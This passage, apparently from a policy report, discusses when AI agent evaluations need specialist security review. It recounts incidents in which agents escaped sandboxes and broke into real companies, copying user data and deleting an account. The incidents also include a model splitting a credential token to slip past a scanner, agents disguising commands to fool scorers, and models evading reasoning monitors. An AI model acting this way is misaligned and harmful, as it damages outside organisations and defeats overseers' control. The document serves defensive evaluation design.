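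A better trigger is anything that connects one run to another. Specialists should review the connection if any of these is true:

- one run can write something that another can read or execute
- several runs use the same credential, or can control the same machine
- something an agent creates can outlast its run and be available to a later one

The reviewer would then treat all the connected agents as a single agent with their combined access and the skill of the strongest model among them. This rule easily covers a team designed to work in one sandbox, and an agent whose helpers stay inside its sandbox and get no credentials it lacks. If the platform's owners can't say which runs share a service, the reviewer should assume they all do.

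Specialists can approve a shared service once, for a stated set of models and permissions, instead of reviewing every test that uses it. They can then review it again when somebody wants to connect a run that has more access than the others. In the earlier example, the scratch folder might be safe for 40 agents that read only public data, but it would need another review before the analyst agent, which has the interview notes, was connected to it.

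A team can check whether runs are separate by having one leave a harmless marker and seeing whether another can find it, both while the first is running and after it has ended. The marker should take several forms, such as a file, a directory name and a request for a package that doesn't exist, because OpenAI's agents communicated through more than the contents of files. If the tests have open internet access, the check can't cover every public site that accepts posts, so the team would have to block posting or search for accounts and messages left by one batch of runs before starting the next.

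## Long runs without a person watching: whether monitoring can replace prior review

Even an organisation that knows which runs share a service may have nobody watching them overnight. Evaluators leave agents unattended because a test can involve thousands of runs, some of which last for hours. If specialists are scarce, an organisation may be tempted to skip the review and rely on supervision during the test. A person could approve risky commands, or software could raise an alarm and stop the run.

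### What an agent can do with more time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's public instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, and the internal model followed those instead. When the sandbox blocked outside access, the internal model took an hour to find a flaw in the sandbox, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that step.

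An agent may also lose track of a test's scope during a long run, even if it respected the scope at first. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during such runs, although extra training helped.

Extra time seems most dangerous when the agent can't complete its task. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had solved, though these made up only 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also took part in the discussions more often. OpenAI set those limits itself, so this probably isn't just because harder tasks take longer.

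A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, cites METR's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the share of unsolved tasks, perhaps because agents passed some impossible tasks in other ways. Some of the 198 tasks may still be difficult rather than impossible.

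An evaluator without security expertise can reduce this risk by confirming that each task has a solution. A time limit also helps, but it may hide what a persistent attacker could achieve, which is often what the test is meant to measure.

### How repetition makes a rare event likely

If each run has a probability p of going out of bounds, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run among n is:

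P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In its first review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is about 35 percent over 10,000 runs. The AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one run with such actions is about 82 percent over 20 runs.

Both estimates depend heavily on what one counts. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same scenario and the same real company, so one could treat those four as a single incident and count three incidents in total. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the institute's 10 runs, so an average across all seven models doesn't describe any of them well.

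| What is counted | Rate per run | Number of future runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, affected runs | 6 in 141,006 | 10,000 | 35% |
| Anthropic, separate incidents | 3 in 141,006 | 10,000 | 19% |
| AI Security Institute, all models | 10 in 122 | 20 | 82% |
| AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 only | 9 in 43 | 20 | 99% |
| AI Security Institute, the other six models | 1 in 79 | 20 | 22% |

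The institute's and Anthropic's figures measure different things, so they don't show that the institute's tests were about 2,000 times as dangerous. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, but the institute counted any action outside the test's scope, including some that harmed nobody. Anthropic's total also covers many kinds of test in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, while the institute's covers one hard challenge, with internet access deliberately left open and faulty instructions in some runs.

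The runs weren't independent either. Some of the institute's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run made later ones more likely. A shared configuration error has a different effect. Suppose a template has a 1 percent chance of being misconfigured, and every run goes out of bounds if it is. Each run then has a 1 percent chance of going out of bounds, and by the formula it is nearly certain that at least one of 1,000 runs will. The true chance is 1 percent, but if the error occurs, it affects all 1,000 runs.

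Prior review works well for shared errors, because fixing the template once protects every run. It is much less useful against an agent that does something strange once in 20,000 runs for reasons nobody foresaw. Supervision during the test is more likely to catch that agent.

### How carefully people approve requests

Human approval is the oldest form of live supervision. The agent asks before it runs a command, and a person says yes or no.

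According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who use the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An agent working overnight could easily make more than 50 requests.

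Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic alternative, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little of their own to lose. People were more careful in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants in the standard approval condition allowed 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw (96 of 238). Their simulated day contained only 18 actions, so they had less time to get tired. Even so, 40 percent is a high failure rate for a safeguard meant to replace a security review.

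Approvers with more expertise might not solve the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and people who approve more actions may simply hear about more incidents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust.

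People may review an agent's work better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that users are reading the plans. An evaluator could therefore reserve human approval for a few important events, such as opening a new network connection.

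Approval during a run doesn't help much at night, when nobody is available to give it. The evaluator loses most of the benefit of an overnight run if the agent waits until morning whenever it has a question, but if it carries on without an answer, it is acting without approval.

### What automatic monitors do

An automatic monitor isn't affected by fatigue. It can either check an action before it happens and block it, or watch what happens and alert somebody.

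Anthropic's classifier for aggressive probing and unexpected internet access blocks any action it flags before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic acknowledges that it previously monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended.

OpenAI's newer system relies more on people to decide whether to pause an activity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected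 to pause the activity.

The system is required for training and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models being monitored. A small evaluator might find that expensive, although a single serious incident could cost far more.

### Why monitoring might be enough

A monitor can catch behaviour that a reviewer would not have predicted. OpenAI's agents took over the package mirror through previously unknown flaws, but a monitoring tool detected the agents scanning the internal network. OpenAI's long-running model passed the company's usual evaluations and showed unwanted behaviour only when staff began to use it under supervision.

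METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also offers some support. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

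The way METR selected these incidents makes that conclusion less reassuring:

- Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models' capabilities. They were the most interesting cases from a quick review of cheating attempts, which had produced more than 100 cheating solutions.
- Twenty-four came from public documents that an AI agent searched. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post.
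- Companies shared the other two anonymously.

The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss an agent that successfully hid its actions. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies didn't catch or report. The catalogue is good evidence that ordinary monitoring catches many kinds of misbehaviour, but not of how much it misses.

METR's later investigation at OpenAI found agents trying to falsify their records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, agents successfully disguised some commands as others, always on a small scale. They were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors see. Such attempts make it important for a monitor to read records from outside the sandbox, as OpenAI's apparently did.

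### What monitors miss

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, its automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but the figure may not apply to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which the check missed 17 percent of real cases where an agent had gone too far. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

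Repeated runs weaken this protection too. Suppose a monitor had blocked 89 percent of the bad runs at the AI Security Institute, reducing their rate from 8.2 to 0.9 percent. The chance of at least one bad run getting through would still reach 82 percent, but after about 190 runs instead of 20. The monitor would be valuable to a team planning 20 runs but insufficient for one planning thousands.

An agent can also divide a forbidden action into steps that each look acceptable. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner stopped the company's long-running model because a command contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the entire run instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new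 safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones the company judged minor.

Monitoring may get harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI has found that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least under adversarial conditions, such as when testers told them to try.

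### How long evaluators took to notice and respond

A monitor that only raises alerts is useful if somebody stops the run in time. The 2026 incidents show that evaluators could lose time both before and after the alert.

| Incident | From the first known action to discovery | From discovery to stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package mirror, June | About a day | On-call staff didn't stop them, and the mirror failed a week later |
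| AI Security Institute, July | Up to three days | Within about an hour |
| OpenAI's cloud systems, 19 July | Not published | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Anthropic's earliest break-ins, April | About three months | The runs had already ended |

The AI Security Institute responded quickly once it received an alert, but the behaviour had begun days earlier. It had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, and acknowledges that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the institute might have taken even longer to notice.

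OpenAI's alert of 27 June came much sooner, but on-call staff let the test continue even though responders had correctly traced the activity to its agents.

On 19 July, the delay after the alert was even more clearly harmful. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took control of a cloud machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented all three.

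OpenAI's current rule addresses this problem directly by requiring a pause when responders are uncertain, instead of letting the run continue. It would also have helped on 27 June, provided the alert counted as serious enough. The responders knew the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed it as a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

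OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. The agents had first reached the internet about three days before the breach, so an alert could come more than a day before the breach and still be too late to keep them inside the test environment.

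An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If an alert took 30 minutes and the decision took another 30, agents working at that average pace could take about 290 actions before anyone paused them.

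Searching transcripts afterwards is slower and can be expensive. For its investigation at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to examine around 1,300 very long transcripts and 70,000 messages and files. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. An evaluator that relies on finding problems later may struggle to establish what happened, even with a complete record of the incident.

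### Which parts of a review monitoring can replace

Whether an alert is good enough depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. In the earlier example of an agent that runs 50 expensive cloud machines overnight, stopping it after one hour instead of twelve would cut the bill from $18,000 to $1,500. Monitoring works well here because the cost builds up gradually.

Monitoring works badly when one action does the damage. An alert can't undo a false police tip or remove a malicious package that strangers have already installed. OpenAI quickly closed its long-running model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The method was harmless, but they could have copied a leaked secret just as easily.

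A blocking monitor avoids this delay if it recognises the action. *Shall We Approve?* proposes an alternative for shell commands: a system that first runs each command in a copy of the sandbox, then checks the effects and undoes them if they go beyond the task. This could protect files from a careless agent. It can't undo an email or form submission that has already reached somebody else's server, so the sandbox still needs limits on its outside connections.

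Monitoring also depends on work done before the test starts. Anthropic asks its partners to specify for the monitor which targets and actions the test permits, because otherwise the monitor can't distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. Someone must also confirm that the monitor covers every route out of the sandbox, that the agent can't change the monitor's records, and that the stop command also ends background jobs and sub-agents. Most of these checks call for a platform specialist, so an evaluator who skips the review because a monitor is running may not know whether the monitor works.

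Anthropic requires partners to verify the sandbox's isolation before each evaluation and to monitor the run, so it doesn't treat its own monitor as a substitute for prior review. It concluded that its earlier tests had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Relying only on a monitor would again leave tests dependent on a single layer.

Live monitoring can still reduce the number of separate reviews. Specialists could approve a sandbox together with its monitor and stopping procedure, and teams could then reuse that setup for overnight runs. The approval should state how long each run can last and how many runs it covers. A team that wants to go from 20 runs to 20,000 should request another review, because a miss rate that was acceptable for the small test may be too high for the large one.

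A run shouldn't need specialist review just because it is long and unsupervised. An agent that works on puzzles for a week in a sealed sandbox, with no credentials or shared services, can do little harm beyond wasting a week of computing. But if the agent also has an outside connection, a credential that can change something, or access to a service that other runs use, there may be nobody there to limit the damage when it oversteps. A specialist should then review the set-up before the run, however good the monitor is.

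The evaluation team can run a drill to test both the monitoring and the people who respond to its alerts. The team closes the sandbox's outside connection and has a supervised agent attempt a harmless action that the test forbids, at an hour when real runs would be unattended. It records how long the monitor takes to raise an alert and how long someone takes to stop the run. If nobody responds until morning, the team should plan its overnight tests as though it had no monitor.

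## Carrying out the review: who does it, what is checked, and four worked cases

A drill can show whether anyone responds to an alarm at night. Before the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, nobody had done the simpler check of whether the test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the environments, run by an outside partner, were online. The company attributes this to a misunderstanding with the partner. Neither knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July.

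The partner was Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for several large AI developers, so a lack of security knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped expose the fault sooner.

### What the models did once they were online

Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to publish its malicious package. In a different task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else the company owned and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

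Anthropic took an especially close look at one of the four runs that attacked this business. In that run, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, deleted an account and copied people's chat histories, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded. It also found accounts on the site that other AI agents had probably created.

In the other July case, an internal research model was partway through its task when the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and the environment shut it down. The model searched for the machine and reached the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and wrongly decided it was a sealed copy. It then scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook its target's neighbours on the network for other contestants' machines, and broke into a real company's systems.

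The model stopped when it recognised the company's name, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. But this may have been luck, because when Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to end the task, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

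### The same partner at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. Again, the prompt ruled out internet access and the target's invented name matched a real domain. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the attack on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own cases.

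Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's case to the fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real business. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that they missed this one because few people knew of the domain. Irregular blames a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its incidents. The two accounts may be compatible, since Irregular writes mainly about the name collision. But a customer who read only Irregular's account might think that withdrawing one scenario had solved the problem, even though an open connection can affect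 every scenario that uses it.

Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a pilot of 50 runs would have had at most about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the problem. A tester who tried to open an outside website from the right place would have found it immediately.

Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection to the internet. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through the machines they were supposed to attack. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. If a reviewer had tried to open a website only from the machine where the agent started, the attempt might have failed in the last three cases, and the environment would have looked sealed. The reviewer has to repeat the attempt from every machine the agent might capture, with any credentials it might find there.

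### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The tester should:

1. Run cybersecurity tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, where the only outside connection is to the model.
2. Keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox.
3. Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
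4. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise closely and keep the internet off, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
5. Confirm that the task has a solution.
6. State in every prompt which targets, actions and network areas are in and out of scope, and phrase the limits as instructions.
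7. Run a live monitor that has been given the scope and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

The practices apply in full to partners that run cybersecurity tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. They don't apply to customers who use a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic was still preparing separate rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. A web browsing test that involves no hacking doesn't clearly fall under the practices either, although the false police tip came from such a test.

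The incidents suggest that, besides confirming before the run that a task has a solution, the tester should make sure that targets stay up for as long as the longest run, and end the run if they don't. The research model's task became impossible when its target shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target, so checking for a solution beforehand wouldn't have helped in either case.

Giving the agent a working way to give up would also help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This precaution seems to take very little effort, and the early Opus 4.6 would evidently have used the option.

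Stating the scope once may not be enough for a long run. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder of the scope as the latest message, the model stopped 90 percent of the time, but only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already misbehaving, so an instruction at the start might work better than they suggest. But the runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a harness could easily repeat the scope during that time.

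The monitor also needs evidence beyond the model's own explanation. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

### Who should do the review

The people who wrote the test know what each machine is for and can answer most questions quickly, but they may have little time. Irregular, for example, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which usually involves thousands of simulations. They can reasonably run a prepared network check before each batch, but they are less suited to deciding what it should cover, because they may overlook a route they already missed when writing the test.

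An internal security team knows the organisation's networks and can refuse to connect a test to them. But it may overlook tests. Anthropic admits that its company-wide security effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Splitting the work between two organisations can also leave a mismatch unnoticed. Irregular's team could have confirmed that its network worked as configured, and Anthropic's could have confirmed that the prompt described a sealed environment, but the fault was that the prompt and the network didn't match. One named person should therefore check both together. OpenAI has said it will review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring and conditions for stopping.

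An outside body is more independent, but it takes longer to bring in and has to protect whatever access it receives. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for calling public models. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

For most tests, the best reviewer is probably an internal specialist who didn't build the environment. An outside body would be more useful for occasionally attacking the shared platform and for investigating after something goes wrong. A small evaluator with no security staff would have to hire someone for both jobs, which is another reason to reuse an approved set-up.

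### What outside investigators have published

The most detailed outside investigation concerns the intrusion at Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to calculate the secret strings that proved success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

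The investigation had several limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. They used AI agents for much of their reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

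OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it disclosed any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Its findings about the agents' behaviour are still valuable because METR could read the agents' reasoning, but they don't show whether OpenAI's rebuilt platform is secure. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of what the agents had done on OpenAI's network and elsewhere.

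Anthropic's incidents show why a later investigation can be worthwhile. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff may share confidential information with it. No findings seem to have appeared yet.

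The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a separate project. Still, the study shows that readers may be unable to check an investigation even when the investigators had good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help others speed up.

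Some reviews involve much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

A specialist who decides whether a test may start needs access to the live network and the authority to refuse. Permission to publish matters much less.

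### Four invented tests

The cases below illustrate how the different views work in practice. They are not a standard, and another reviewer could reasonably reach different decisions.

| Test | Sorting by tools | Sorting by model | Strong isolation for every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only questions, unreleased model, filters off | No specialist | Specialist review, on a strict reading | No separate review |
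| Recorded web pages, released model | One check of the page store | No specialist | Standard platform, with the store approved once |
| Shell and package mirror, released model | Specialist review | Light check | A frozen package collection, or a review of the mirror |
| Unattended team with cloud access, unreleased model, reduced safeguards | Specialist review | Specialist review | Specialist review and extra layers of protection |

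### A text-only question test

A team gives an unreleased model, with its filters off, 500 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The model returns a letter for each question, and a program compares the letters with an answer key.

An organisation that decides which tests need review based on the model's tools would let this test go ahead. One that sends every unreleased model with reduced safeguards to a specialist would hold the test for review, even though the model has no way to act. An organisation with a standard platform would run the test there without further discussion.

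The specialist's time seems better spent elsewhere, provided the authors confirm that the model provider has switched off any web search or code execution on its own servers and that the grading program never runs what the model writes. If the team later adds programming questions and runs the answers, the test is no longer text-only.

Unlike a list of tools, sorting by model does draw attention to the team's key to an unreleased model with its filters off. That key would be far more useful to a thief than the one METR lost. The team should store its key securely and limit who can use it, but a standard procedure can cover that.

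### An agent reading recorded web pages

A released model with its usual safeguards answers research questions using 20,000 saved pages. Its search tool and page reader can access only those pages. It has no shell or access to private data.

Here sorting by tools leads to a better decision than sorting by model. The pages may contain planted instructions, but a misled agent could do little except give a wrong answer. That holds only if the store is really closed, so a specialist should check it once. An organisation that sorts by model might skip this check because the model is already public. If the store fetched missing pages from the live web, the agent could do what Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the Philadelphia police site.

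The authors can test the store by requesting a page they never saved. The request should fail, and the network logs should show no attempt to contact the real site. On a platform that blocks outside traffic by default, a badly configured store would simply return an error.

If the team switched to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, sorting by model would require a specialist. The other two approaches would require one only if the new model was much stronger than those the platform's reviewers had considered. With a closed store and no shell, a short repeat of the earlier check should be enough.

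### A coding agent with a shell and a package mirror

A released model with its usual safeguards fixes 300 bugs in open-source programs. It has a shell in an ordinary container and gets packages from an on-demand mirror that other teams also use.

The three approaches disagree most about this test. An organisation that sorts by tools would call in a specialist because the agent has a shell, an indirect internet connection and access to a shared service. One that sorts by model could object that a public model with its safeguards on is unlikely to find an unknown flaw in the mirror and isn't trying to. That is a fair point about the agent, but it overlooks the other teams. If one of them runs a hacking test through the same mirror that night, its agents could take over the mirror and supply the coding agent with altered packages.

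The team knows in advance which bugs and programs the test includes, so it can avoid the argument by using a frozen collection of packages. The test could then run on an approved platform without its own review. If some tasks need the live mirror, the mirror's reviewers should not allow hacking tests on it.

### An unattended team with cloud access

A developer asks an outside partner to test whether eight agents can take over a fictional company's cloud account. The agents run on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The partner plans 400 runs over a weekend, with nobody watching.

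Every approach requires specialist review in this case, but the reviewers could disagree about what would make the test acceptable. A reviewer who starts from tools would want to reduce the agents' permissions. But the test measures whether the agents can gain more permissions, so the limits have to apply to the account instead. It should contain nothing real, have no link to the organisation's other accounts, and be unable to open services to the internet.

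A reviewer applying Anthropic's rules would object sooner, because a real cloud account is an outside connection. The partner could simulate the cloud service inside the sandbox, or ask for an exception and show that it can reliably stop a stray run.

The imitation would be safer, but it might lack the very weaknesses that the developer wants the agents to look for. AISI found the serious flaw in its research platform by attacking a realistic staging copy. If the developer needs that realism, the reviewer should at least make the partner do the following before the weekend:

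- try to reach the internet from every machine in the exercise and with every credential that the partner has planted there
- let one closely supervised group of agents try to escape, with the internet off
- confirm that the stop command ends all eight agents and any jobs they have started
- run a first batch during working hours, then delete the account and check that nothing from it reaches the next batch

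An organisation that gives every test strong isolation would add a second boundary, such as a separate firewall that the cloud account's permissions can't change. This is sensible under either approach, because the agents' task is to gain control of the account. If the partner can't show that the stop command works, the weekend run should wait.

### When to review again

An approval should name the models, tools, outside connections and organisations it covers. A change to any of them should reopen the review, though the reviewer may need to repeat only part of it.

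A new model can be less inclined to break out of a sandbox but more capable of doing so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The 3.1 percent figure is not a good reason to relax the sandbox for Mythos 5.2, because it is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

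The low rate may not carry over to another test either. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the simulated tasks that Anthropic reported in September, yet it went outside this weakened sandbox in about a fifth of the scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The reviewer should therefore repeat the supervised escape attempt for each new model. There is less need to recheck the account permissions if nobody has changed them.

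A new tool needs a check of what it can reach and what it adds to the existing tools. New routes are easier to miss because people often add them for reasons unrelated to the test. For example, an engineer might connect a service that collects logs or share a folder to save time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes regular automated security testing in its plan for the company's research infrastructure. Such testing could catch changes that nobody reported.

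A new partner should get a full review, since both the environment and the division of responsibility are new. The developer should also find out who else uses the partner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had incidents in Irregular's environments, so when one customer discovers a fault, the others should reopen their approvals the same day. Contracts could require the partner to tell its other customers about the fault.

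Some approvals can go out of date even if the test doesn't change. Irregular notes that after engineers have checked a fictional company's name, somebody may register a real domain that matches it. Irregular therefore wants to revalidate its tests before each run. A team can avoid this problem by giving its fictional companies domains ending in ".example" or ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.
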